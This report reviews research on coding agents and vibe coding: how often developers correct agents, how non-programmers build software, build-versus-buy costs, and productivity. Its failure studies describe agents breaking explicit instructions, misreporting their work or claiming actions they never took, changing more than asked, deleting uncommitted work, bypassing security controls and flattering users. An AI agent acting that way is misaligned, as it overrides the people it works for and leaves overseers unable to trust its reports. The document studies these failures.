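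"Half of all turns" overstates how often agents make mistakes, because the model that labelled the turns was instructed to count a change of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as pushback. In a test on 100 prompts, the model agreed with human labels on whether there was pushback in 79.

### What people correct

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They analysed 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 came from the April release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories in a project's files. They used a model to find episodes in which the developer's own messages showed that the agent had departed from what they asked for or wanted. A second pass removed the 46% of episodes that lacked enough support in the conversation. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118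 and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

By this standard, agents went wrong about once in every 20 developer messages in command-line sessions, where people tend to hand over larger tasks, and about once in every eight in code editors. These rates are lower than SWE-chat's "half of all turns" mostly because the definitions differ, so any single figure for how often people have to correct an agent depends on the definition used.

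| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or restriction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran malformed commands | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can fall under several headings. The most common complaint is that the agent overrode a decision the developer had made. Faulty code ranks fourth. One developer asked for a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. People make few of the execution decisions, but they evidently care about those few.

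In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes out of 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent deleted uncommitted work. Tang and colleagues warn that this does not prove agents are safe, because developers were there to stop them. In command-line sessions, where people watch less closely, a larger share of the damage extended beyond the code, for example to live websites.

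The conversation showed a fix in only 9% of episodes. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91%, the agent corrected itself in 3%, and the developer took over in 5.5%. These proportions partly reflect the method, which counted an episode only if the developer complained. It would therefore rarely capture an agent catching its own mistake first, and would miss a developer quietly repairing the code.

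Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell. A growing share of the remaining episodes involved agents breaking instructions or giving inaccurate reports, and a shrinking share involved faulty code, so the agents were improving faster at programming than at following instructions.

### Giving up, and supervising

How often people give up is harder to establish. Anthropic's figures of 19% for novices and 5–7% for others cover only troubled sessions that produced no code. SWE-chat omits abandoned sessions altogether, because a session never reaches the public record if the user throws away its output. Baumann and colleagues found an average success score of 73 out of 100 in the sessions they have, but calculated that it would be about 59 if people had abandoned another 20% of sessions, each scored as zero.

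Surveys capture some of what the logs miss. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) analysed 203 usable responses, out of 583 submissions, from developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Developers also gave their reasons for sometimes leaving the agent out: 59% can do some tasks more quickly or easily by hand, 51% want to understand a problem or practise a skill, and 38% find that steering the agent can be more work than the task.

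While an agent works, 57% watch its output and step in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in are that the agent has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). When instructions are ambiguous, 57% would like the agent to pause, but agents ask a question in only 3% of turns.

Developers differ widely in how much work they hand over to agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained only 2%. Anthropic's 70% and 20% are therefore averages over people with quite different habits.

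Reviewing the agent's code and checking its actions before approving them were also separate habits. An agent may ask permission to delete files or read a file of passwords, and neither action necessarily leaves a trace in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's earlier study that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

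Some people also leave the checking to the model. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 11,579 sessions in the code editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot, found that developers rarely describe the whole task at the start and add to the description as they see what the model produces. When something breaks, they tend to paste in the error message instead of looking for the cause. They ask the model how the program behaves instead of reading the code, and they ask it to review or test what it wrote. Anthropic treats "what counts as finished" as a planning decision, and people may well make it. But if the model also supplies the evidence that the work is finished, the person is largely approving the model's own account of its work.

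### Failures that people don't notice

All of these counts depend on somebody noticing the problem. Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, examined how noticeable different failures are. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for complaints about how an agent had carried out a job, leaving out cases where it simply couldn't solve the problem. They first drew up a list of 23 types of failure, by reading 120 posts that described one and having a model look for missing types in larger samples. A model then used the list to find 6,623 reported failures in the whole collection. The most frequently reported types were:

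- running on without making progress (15.4%)
- ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%)
- departing from the agreed plan (11.5%)
- reporting actions it never took (10.3%)

People post about what annoys or alarms them, so these percentages describe complaints and not how often each failure happens.

Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users five short scenarios each and asked whether they had experienced the failure in each one. Before reading any scenarios, only 36 could describe a specific failure of their own. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Surveys that rely on memory, including Wu and colleagues', probably also miss many failures because people forget them.

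Users rated the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control was the clearest example, and taking a consequential step without asking was another. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and many had never experienced the failure they were rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than did people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They may have learned to cope with it, or they may have experienced only milder cases, since they wouldn't know about serious failures they hadn't noticed.

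The most common remedy users proposed was changing their instructions (36% of responses). For agents that overstepped their authority, people more often suggested restricting what the agent could do, and for agents that misreported their work, checking it by hand. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant discarded the changes, redid the fix alone and resolved to read the changed lines before every commit instead of trusting the agent's summary. The van manager can also tighten her instructions, but she can't read the changed lines.

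## What must a person know to build software without reading the code?

A person who can't read code can influence a program only through what they write to the model and what they notice when they try the result. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested which skills help under those conditions, with 100 students from universities in Zurich. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data.

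### An experiment with the code hidden

All the students had completed an introductory computer science course, had used language models for programming and knew English at an advanced level. About half studied engineering or technology. They worked on a platform the researchers had built to resemble a commercial app builder, with a chat on the left and the running application on the right. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, wrote the code. The platform blurred the code as it appeared, and students could not open the files. They could only type requests, try the application and go back to an earlier version.

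Students got a working sample of each application to explore, and had to reproduce or extend it by describing it in their own words. The researchers provided no written description because students could have pasted it into the chat. Two of the three applications had familiar purposes, planning meals and scheduling exams and courses. The third was a toy with deliberately opaque labels, so that the model couldn't rely on what similar applications usually do. A banner showed students whether they had tried every feature of the sample, and in all but three of the 300 submissions they had, so low scores rarely came from overlooking a feature.

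One of the researchers graded each feature on a four-point scale without knowing whose work it was. The average result was 45 out of 100, partly because several students ran out of time when they were close to a working solution. Each student also took three tests:

- **Computer science:** 12 questions, written in pseudocode, on definitions, on what a given program does and on how to complete one.
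- **Writing:** an essay of 300 to 450 words explaining a technical concept from their studies to an educated adult outside the field. Two graders marked it, and a third stepped in when they differed by more than ten points out of 100.
- **General reasoning:** 16 short puzzles with words, letter series, patterns and rotated shapes.

### What the correlations amount to

A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Results on the applications had a correlation of .39 with the computer science test, .35 with the reasoning test and .29 with the essay. The computer science and essay scores were nearly unrelated to each other (.13).

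Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Computer science scores alone account for about 15% of the variation in students' results, and writing scores alone for about 8%. Together they account for 21%.

These scores are a weak basis for predicting how any one student will do. Results typically lay about 19 points from the average. Predictions from the computer science test would still typically be wrong by about 17.5 points, and adding the essay mark would reduce that to about 17. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, then of two students picked at random, the one with the better computer science score would build the better applications about 63% of the time, and the one with the better essay mark would do so about 59% of the time.

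Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since the tests were short and a model can produce quite different programs from the same request. Noise also weakens measured correlations, so the true ones may be somewhat stronger.

People who are good at puzzles tend to do well on many tests, so the researchers also adjusted for students' reasoning scores. The correlation for computer science fell to .28, which chance would rarely produce. For writing it fell to .19, with a plausible range from just below zero to .39. Writing may still matter on its own, but the study is too small to tell.

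An analysis of the prompts gives some reason to think it does. An expert who did not know the students' other scores graded each student's prompts for coherence, clarity and a suitable level of detail. Prompt quality correlated at .35 with the essay mark and at .48 with the finished applications, a higher correlation than any of the three tests had. Statistically, it accounted for about half of the link between writing and performance, so good essay writers seem to have done better partly because they wrote clearer prompts. However, the expert graded the whole series of prompts for each task, so some of the .48 correlation could come from students writing messier prompts because their applications kept failing.

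It is less obvious why computer science helps people who can't see the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science courses teach people to break a problem into parts and think through the steps, or give them useful vocabulary. Familiarity with the tools doesn't explain the benefit. More frequent users of language models did slightly worse on the applications (a correlation of −.26), and their computer science scores were no higher or lower than other students'.

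Because everyone had taken at least one course, the study doesn't show what a person with no training could do. It also doesn't show that taking a course would make anyone better at this.

### What beginners leave out

An earlier study makes the vocabulary explanation look weak. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,749 prompts written in early 2023 by 80 students who had taken exactly one programming course. Each student saw a few inputs with the correct outputs and described in words what the program should do. A model wrote code from the description, and the platform ran it on the examples. If the code failed, the student could revise the prompt or give up.

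One task was to calculate a grocery bill. A student explained that the program should multiply each item's quantity by its price, add the results and apply the tax. The code failed because the expected answers had two decimal places and the prompt didn't mention rounding. The student added a sentence about rounding, and the next version passed.

For each task, experienced teachers listed the pieces of information that a good prompt would contain, such as the rounding rule. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained all of these pieces and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The 40% is generous, since some of those prompts succeeded only because the student had typed in the expected answers or because names in the code revealed the missing information.

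To test whether vocabulary matters, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in prompts with beginners' words, and beginners' words with technical terms, then gave the prompts to two versions of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Correcting a student's terms did not reliably improve the results. A few wrong words did make them worse, such as "print" instead of "return", or "set" instead of "list", because a set is a different kind of data.

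Students who got stuck usually didn't realise what was missing from their prompts. Students whose revisions led back to the same wrong result eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for other students. Three quarters of the revisions in these loops only reworded the prompt.

### Do newer models fill in the gaps?

The model those students used is now very old, and current models are much better at inferring what people usually want. They still can't infer a fact that only the user knows. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, a paper from July 2026, compared complete and incomplete prompts in mathematics, medicine and programming. The complete prompts did better by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points, and the models were poor at detecting missing information.

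A model can also question the user about what they want. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 jobs based on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The model received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, another model that had the full requirements, before building the software without further help. In a separate run, it answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on the questions, with half marks for partial answers, and passing all the tests on 67 of the 100 jobs.

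Across the nine models, those that understood the requirements better also delivered more working software (a correlation of .89). Stronger models are probably better at both, so this doesn't prove that understanding the client made the difference. The agents were also instructed to ask about important details, which agents rarely do in ordinary sessions. In *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated non-expert users who were terse, rambling, vague or self-contradictory, and found that even leading models tended to start building a website without clearing up what the user meant.

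An agent's clarifying questions help more with some gaps in a request than with others. According to *AM-Bench* (2026), agents succeeded 12.5 points less often when a request left out the goal than when it stated the goal ambiguously, and asking would raise success on unclear goals by an estimated 15 points. When the request left out a restriction, the disadvantage was 33.6 points even after the estimated benefit of asking. An agent may have no reason to ask about a restriction it doesn't suspect, so if only the manager may cancel other people's van bookings, she should say so at the start.

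More detail is not always better, though. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identified 47 programming problems on which less precise wording consistently improved the code. In one, stating that a number was prime led models to use a technique for prime numbers when a more general method was right. These puzzles have known answers, and a precise detail can lead the model to the wrong textbook method. An office's cancellation rule has no textbook answer, so if the prompt leaves it out, the model can only get it right by luck.

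A short lesson may help people learn to supply the right information, but the evidence is uncertain. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) randomly assigned sessions of engineering students to one of two 45-minute lessons. One taught students to describe a program's input, output, rules and unusual cases, and the other taught them to read simple code. Among the 55 students analyzed, scores on a test like the one in the 2023 study rose by 10.8 percentage points after the first lesson and 1.1 after the second. The difference is less than one problem out of eight, and the estimate is uncertain enough to include no effect. Students with more programming experience solved more problems.

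Confidence grew much faster than skill, rising by 35 points in the group that practised prompting and by 22 points in the group whose skill hardly improved.

### Knowing that the code may be wrong

A person must be able to write a complete prompt and recognise a wrong result. The evidence on the second skill comes mostly from what people say about themselves.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally between non-programmers, novices and professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The three groups gave similar ratings on code quality, tending to agree that generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly, and that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed.

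The groups differed in what they did when something broke. The middle answers were:

| Statement | Non-programmers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If an error occurs, I reprompt instead of manually debugging" | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| "Sometimes I give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code" | 4 | 3 | 2 |

About 45% of professionals said that they always check generated code before using it. Only among non-programmers did anyone say that they never do.

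Fawzy and colleagues call this a gap between perception and action, in which awareness of the risk is widespread but the ability to do something about it depends on experience. They present the gap as an interpretation for others to test, and some of their results complicate it. The groups didn't differ reliably in how carefully they said they test or review code, or in how far they trust code they don't understand. A non-programmer who reports careful testing probably means trying out the program, while a professional may mean reading the code. The questions about quality were also general, so respondents could agree that generated code is "fragile" without any idea of how it might fail.

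Once the researchers accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without AI, the label "non-programmer" or "professional" added no further information. This is weaker evidence against the importance of a programming background than it seems, because hours spent coding are a large part of that background. Nearly half of the non-programmers never coded without AI, while about half of the professionals coded without it for at least 11 hours a week. People who coded more without AI relied less on reprompting and checked more often.

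Students with some training also report more confidence in instructing an agent than in judging its code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) covers a course where students directed coding agents. Just over half of the students had been programming for three to five years. While 61% believed they could write instructions that would get the agent to produce the result they wanted, only 36% believed they could judge whether the code was correct.

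Reprompting can be a reasonable way to fix software, but a person who knows no other method can do little when it fails. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes a non-professional who pasted in 31 error messages in a row.

### Why does occupation matter so little in real sessions?

The Zurich experiment differs in almost every respect from the study of Claude Code sessions described in the previous section, and their findings appear to conflict. The Zurich students who knew more computer science built better applications. In the Claude Code sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations were only five percentage points less likely to reach verified success, and Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant.

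| | Thorgeirsson and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reproduce or extend a small web application against the clock | Whatever the person brought |
| People | Students with at least one computer science course | People who had chosen to use a coding agent |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025 | The Claude models in use from October 2025 to April 2026 |
| What they measured about the person | Test scores | Occupation and expertise, inferred from the transcript |
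| What counted as success | A person's grade for each feature | A model's judgement, plus evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation |

There is little evidence that better models explain the difference. If improving models were making programming knowledge unnecessary, the gap between occupations should have narrowed as they improved. Success rates rose in both groups over the seven months, but the five-point gap stayed the same. Better models could still explain part of the difference, because seven months is a short time and the Zurich model predates that period.

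Sorting people by occupation also obscures any effect of programming knowledge, but the choice of task probably matters more. In Zurich, everyone had to build the same three applications, whereas people in real sessions choose their own tasks. A lawyer may automate a simple check on contracts while an engineer alters a payment system, and each counts as one success. Anthropic notes that expert users' troubled sessions involved work worth about twice as much as novices'. If people outside software mostly attempt what they expect to manage, their success rate will look good regardless of how much they know about programming.

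The Zurich tasks also left almost no room for domain expertise, such as knowledge of nutrition or exam timetables, because the sample application contained all the rules. An accountant automating her own reconciliation already has the kind of information that the beginners in the 2023 study left out of their prompts, and she may not need a computer science course to supply it.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) offers a useful comparison. Computer science students built a small game from a written list of requirements, some with a coding agent and some with a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets. With the chatbot, students who had done better on a quiz about web programming built better games. With the agent, the quiz didn't predict the quality of the game at all, and nearly everyone did well. Most of the agent users' prompts simply copied the requirements. Knowledge of programming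 seems to matter much less once somebody else has written the specification. (The quiz did predict how well students understood their code afterwards.)

How each study measured success also affects the comparison. In Zurich, a grader checked every feature, but in a real session the user's own "that works, thanks" can count as evidence of success. The van manager might thank the model for a page that still has the faulty overlap rule. If non-programmers miss more faults, as the survey suggests, their sessions will include more of these mistaken successes, and the true gap between occupations is larger than five points.

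Both studies suggest that the outcome depends on how precisely a person can say what the program must do. Knowing some programming improves the odds of success, but it doesn't explain most of the difference between people's results. Neither study shows that people who have never programmed do as well as programmers.

The two kinds of knowledge also help people catch different faults. The van manager can work out the overlap rule because she knows how her office uses the van, and no programmer could work it out for her. She needs to know something about how programs work to ask about simultaneous bookings or what the server sends to every browser, but she doesn't need to be able to write a program. She could catch those two faults without reading the code, as long as she knew to ask. Neither study tested for faults of this kind.

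## Who builds software without being a programmer, and when does it pay?

Nobody has properly counted the people who, like the van manager, build software without being programmers. Companies that sell software-building tools paid for most of the available figures, which mostly describe people who already use the tools.

### Who the new builders are

The nearest thing to an outside estimate comes from July 2026 Gallup figures reported in Shimel's *Hello, My Name Is … and I Am an AI Builder* (2026). Gallup found that 52% of US employees used AI in their jobs and that 16% of those users had it help with coding, which is about 8% of all employees, including professional programmers. The share who aren't programmers should be smaller, unless people who make things in an app builder don't think of it as coding. The figures may also leave out the self-employed and hobbyists.

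All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics*, a survey of 1,000 US adults done with the app-builder company Base44, found that 13% had tried vibe coding. That figure includes people who may have tried it only once or at home, so it is a lower bar than use at work. The survey also found that 59% had an idea for an app, tool or website they wanted to build, a result that Base44 has a commercial interest in.

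In May 2026, the firm Centiment surveyed 818 US workers for Zapier, which sells software that connects other programs to each other. All of them had used AI coding tools in the past year to build or deploy a working tool for their job. Of these workers, 34% had neither taken college programming courses nor worked as developers (Gillespie, 2026, *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*).

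The 34% is a share of people who had already succeeded, so it can't show how many non-programmers build software, and it leaves out anyone who tried and gave up. Some of the group may also have taught themselves to code. As many as 71% of the group use assistants inside existing coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, which a person who had never seen code would have little reason to use.

They mostly make tools for analysing or displaying data (41%), forms and surveys (39%) and chatbots (37%). Thirty percent went from idea to working tool in less than a day, and 54% said most or all of their tools were still in use. More than half (56%) had built something for customers or the public. Nearly all (92%) had run into a major problem, most often bugs (38%) or worries about security and privacy (37%), but so had 90% of the builders with formal training. These percentages come from about 280 people,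 so each could be off by roughly six points through chance alone.

In a survey that wasn't run by a vendor, Fawzy and colleagues found that non-programmers were drawn to vibe coding mainly because it let them build things they otherwise couldn't, while novices more often wanted to learn. The researchers set the size of each group, so the survey doesn't show how common non-programmers are.

### What Lovable and Replit count

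The app-builder companies publish much larger numbers. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the company's builders are in "self-identified non-technical roles". But that category includes founders, some of whom may have programmed for years. Over half of the users Lovable surveyed said they were building a business. Most don't yet make money from their projects, according to *5 Surprising Things We Just Learned About the People Who Use Lovable* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Lovable* that the company's data are self-reported and unaudited.

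In August, Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reported more than 60 million projects since November 2024 and over 900 million visits a month to the applications people had built. That is about 15 visits per project per month. A few popular sites probably receive most of them, so the typical project may have no users except its builder. The company also says it has reached employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, but one employee at each would be enough for that. Constantin (2026), in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*, reports that staff often found the tool themselves. Verna (2026), who runs growth at Lovable, reports in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that by November users were starting 1.2 million projects a week.

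Replit began as a code editor and turned towards people who can't code. "We don't care about professional coders anymore," its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in Semafor's *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs*. Two months later Masad told Poyar (2025), for *Inside Replit's path to $100M ARR*, that Replit's agent had made more than two million apps in six months without requiring users to write a line of code. Programmers could use the agent too, and may have made many of the apps. Only 100,000 of the apps, about 5%, were running in production.

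Most public reports of Replit's claim of 50 million users are second-hand, such as *Replit AI Statistics* on Panto's company blog. A newsletter, *Replit Bets On Non-Coders*, describes the 50 million as registered users. If so, the total would include people who signed up once and never came back, and programmers who joined when Replit was mainly a place to write code.

### Two people who built their own tools

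Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no programming background, wanted an application for managing school trips. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) reproduces the specification she wrote in Romanian. Its rules include that a class must have 10 to 27 pupils and that only pupils in a class may join its trip. Google AI Studio produced the application in about seven minutes.

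Testing the application took more than 24 hours of work. The list of pupils who hadn't paid left out dates of birth, which are needed to tell apart pupils with the same name, and it showed everyone on the trip instead of only those who owed money. Her co-author, a computer scientist who had built her applications until then, did part of the testing and added four technical requirements to the specification. He also built a version by hand for comparison, in about four hours. The paper concludes that almost anybody can vibe code, but one case can't establish that, especially when an expert helped.

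Tom Scheinfeldt, who works in digital humanities, logged his swims in an app whose developers were discontinuing the version for individuals. Nothing else in the app store could turn a typed workout into data, so he had Claude build a replacement that also tracks gym sessions. In *Vibe coding, one year later* (2026), he reports that he then built a recipe box and a notes app, and that he never looked at the code. However, he has run software projects before, and he set up the code repository and hosting himself.

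Scheinfeldt thinks the method works best for software you make for yourself. When he built a scheduling application for other academics, Claude's questions about the users took the place of listening to the users themselves, and he ended up designing for his own preferences.

### Building, buying or hiring

Suppose the van manager can build her page, subscribe to a booking product for $720 a year, or pay a contractor $3,000. The numbers in this example are invented. The cost of building is the value of the time she spends specifying and testing the page, plus the tool's fees, upkeep, and the chance of a failure multiplied by what it would cost.

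| First-year cost of building | If a failure would cost $5,000 | If a failure would cost $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours specifying, at $40 an hour | $240 | $240 |
| Tool fees | $300 | $300 |
| Twelve hours of upkeep, at $40 an hour | $480 | $480 |
| 2% chance of a failure | $100 | $2,000 |
| Total | $1,120 | $3,020 |

With the smaller loss, building costs far less than hiring the contractor but $400 more than the subscription. It doesn't catch up in the second year either, because fees, upkeep and risk still come to $880. Upkeep is the largest item, and if it took two hours instead of twelve, building would cost the same as the subscription. A person who enjoys the work might count their hours as free, which lowers the total to $400, but 24 hours of testing, as in Bucharest, would add $960.

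Often there is no product to compare a self-built tool with. The University of Cincinnati's *Coding without code*, which promotes its own training sessions, lists routine tasks too minor for a company to buy a tool for, so the alternative is to keep doing them by hand.

Now suppose that no booking product fits the office and that a failure would cost $100,000, perhaps because the page also holds customers' medical details. Building would cost $3,020, which is $20 more than hiring a contractor who removes the risk entirely. That assumption is generous, and if the contractor only cut the chance of failure to 0.5%, hiring would cost $3,500 in all and building would again cost less.

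The $2,000 is also an average over many offices. An office that could not survive losing $100,000 should be willing to pay more than $2,000 to avoid the risk. The 2% is a guess, and someone who can't read the code will find it hard to guess well.

### "The Customer Is the Builder"

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, ask whether organisations are starting to make this choice differently. A vendor can spread the cost of development over thousands of customers, which is why buying has usually been cheaper. But a customer who builds needs only the functions it uses. A firm that pays for a professional image editor to crop pictures and remove backgrounds could replace it with something much smaller. Malo and colleagues compare the two costs over a period of months:

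```
buying   = price + connecting it to other systems
           + administration + cost of being locked in

building = writing it + checking it + moving data across
           + hosting and maintenance + expected cost of failure
```

They then adjust for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, which can favour either building or buying. The software substitution frontier is their name for the tasks where building comes out cheaper. Under their formula, the van example understates the cost of buying, because $720 is only the price. Ten hours spent connecting the booking product to the staff calendar would add $400 and make the two options equal.

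Malo and colleagues expect the frontier to move outward as agents improve, starting with narrow tools such as screen recorders. Since 2023, the length of task that leading agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, has doubled about every 129 days. This might affect vendors before they lose a sale, because a customer who could credibly build the software can bargain over the price. Malo and colleagues don't estimate any of the costs in their formula, but they look for signs of the change in public data.

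One sign of how language models affect the amount of software people write is the number of new packages on the registries for four programming languages. Packages are code that programmers publish for others to install. Annual growth in new Python packages fell from 26% before ChatGPT to 1% after it, then rose to 23% after February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code. For Rust, the figures were 39%, 19% and 123%.

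After screening out many short-lived packages, they also fitted a trend line to the logarithm of the monthly counts and allowed its slope to change at both dates. The table shows each change in yearly growth in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm. A rise of 17.9 means that the yearly growth factor is about 1.2 times what it was on the previous trend.

| Registry | Change after December 2022 | Change after February 2025 | Same, as a multiple | Date that fits the second bend best |
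|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | −15.5 | +17.9 | 1.2 | August 2024 |
| crates.io (Rust) | −19.3 | +119.6 | 3.3 | August 2025 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | +10.4 | +84.9 | 2.3 | May 2025 |
| Packagist (PHP) | −5.8 | +55.1 | 1.7 | August 2025 |

Malo and colleagues warn that these series cannot establish that agents caused the growth, because spam, changes in the registries' policies and changes in who publishes code could also have contributed. They tried every month from August 2024 to August 2025 as the turning point, and for three of the four registries the best fit fell at one end of that range, so the real turning point may lie outside it. In Python, the rise did little more than reverse the earlier slowdown. Programmers also write most packages, and a teacher's trip planner would never appear on a registry.

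Another sign is the number of projects that copy commercial products. For 12 products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, an automated screen found 575 open-source projects that seemed to do the same job, a third of them created after February 2025. Malo and colleagues treat 575 as an upper limit, and only 45 projects named the product they were replacing. They also describe the Craft suite, whose developers used agents to produce 12 applications in 12 days, intended as alternatives to programs such as Photoshop and Excel. According to the project's own roadmaps, the median application is 50% ready for real work.

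There is much less evidence that customers have stopped buying software. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, the national accounts value in-house software by developers' pay, so they would not include a tool that an office manager built.

Surveys give weak evidence for the opposite. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Malo and colleagues, with 1,719 responses from 97 nations, 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one product or feature because it could build the functionality with coding agents. One small feature would be enough to count, and the survey did not check whether the replacement worked. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, 18.6% of those who build in-house tools said they were replacing paid vendors, while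 77.3% were writing small scripts.

### What a subscription also pays for

The usual reply is that firms pay for more than features. A vendor provides support when the system fails, issues updates, and keeps records that several departments share. It may also take on some of the legal compliance work and some of the blame when something goes wrong. Malo and colleagues accept much of this. They cite David Klotz, who argues that cheaper development is most likely to change whether firms build or buy commodity utilities and custom applications that give them an advantage, and that regulated and critical systems will be harder to replace.

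The reply is strongest where many people depend on the same data. If the van manager leaves, somebody has to look after a page that nobody in the office understands, and inheriting a payroll system that way would be far worse. Organisations are also slow to change systems, as Scheinfeldt notes, which protects the vendors they already use. McLachlan (2026), in *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, writes on Replit's blog that staff outside engineering still cannot change a software company's core product, though the post announces a feature meant to alter that.

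The reply is much weaker for a tool with one user and no sensitive data. A subscription doesn't guarantee continuity either, since Scheinfeldt started building because a vendor was withdrawing its app. Some cases fall between those extremes, such as Archie, an internal tool for researching customer accounts that a product team at the software company Lucid built after evaluating commercial ones. According to Malo and colleagues, the team mentions usage costs, code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance.

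If Malo and colleagues are right, the share of in-house builders who are replacing paid vendors should rise above 18.6% by 2028, and the most exposed vendors should be under pressure on prices or sales by 2031. They write that the strong form of their warning is wrong if agents keep improving while such measures stay flat.

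## How much faster do professional programmers work with these tools?

Whether a language model saves a professional programmer time depends on how long she takes to describe the task and check the result, and how often she ends up writing the code herself.

### When the tool saves time

Suppose a task would take 60 minutes by hand. With a model, the programmer spends 10 minutes specifying it and 15 minutes checking the code that comes back. If the code is good, she finishes in 25 minutes. If it isn't, she throws it away and does the 60 minutes of work as well, which makes 85. Over many such tasks, the average is:

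```
time with the tool = specifying + checking + (chance of failure × time by hand)
                   = 10 + 15 + (chance of failure × 60)
```

The result is less than 60 minutes only if the model succeeds more than 25 times in 60, or about 42% of the time.

| How often the model succeeds | Average time | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67 minutes | 12% longer |
| 42% | 60 minutes | No difference |
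| 60% | 49 minutes | 18% shorter |
| 80% | 37 minutes | 38% shorter |
| 100% | 25 minutes | 58% shorter |

A programmer breaks even when the model's success rate equals the time spent specifying and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. If specifying and checking take 25 minutes, the model must succeed 83% of the time to break even on a 30-minute fix in familiar code, but only 14% of the time on a three-hour job in unfamiliar code. Long jobs usually need more specifying and checking, though, and models fail at them more often.

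This calculation is crude. It ignores any usable code that a failed attempt leaves behind, which makes the tool look worse than it is. On the other hand, programmers seldom give up after one failure, and each new prompt takes more time. The calculation also leaves out faults that slip past the check, which someone has to deal with later. It assumes that the programmer works on one thing at a time, whereas someone using an agent may do another job while the agent runs.

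Programmers describe a shift towards specifying and checking. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. 82% of participants felt they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe coined the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the model, evaluating its output and correcting it. These findings are based on programmers' impressions, though, and programmers can badly misjudge where their time goes.

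### Trials of code completion

The most quoted figure comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They asked developers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and gave one group GitHub Copilot, which then offered only code completion. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), which reports a later trial at Microsoft, the experiment took place in spring 2022 with 95 professional programmers, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people finished. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a plausible range of 21% to 89% for the time saved. Three of the 2023 paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

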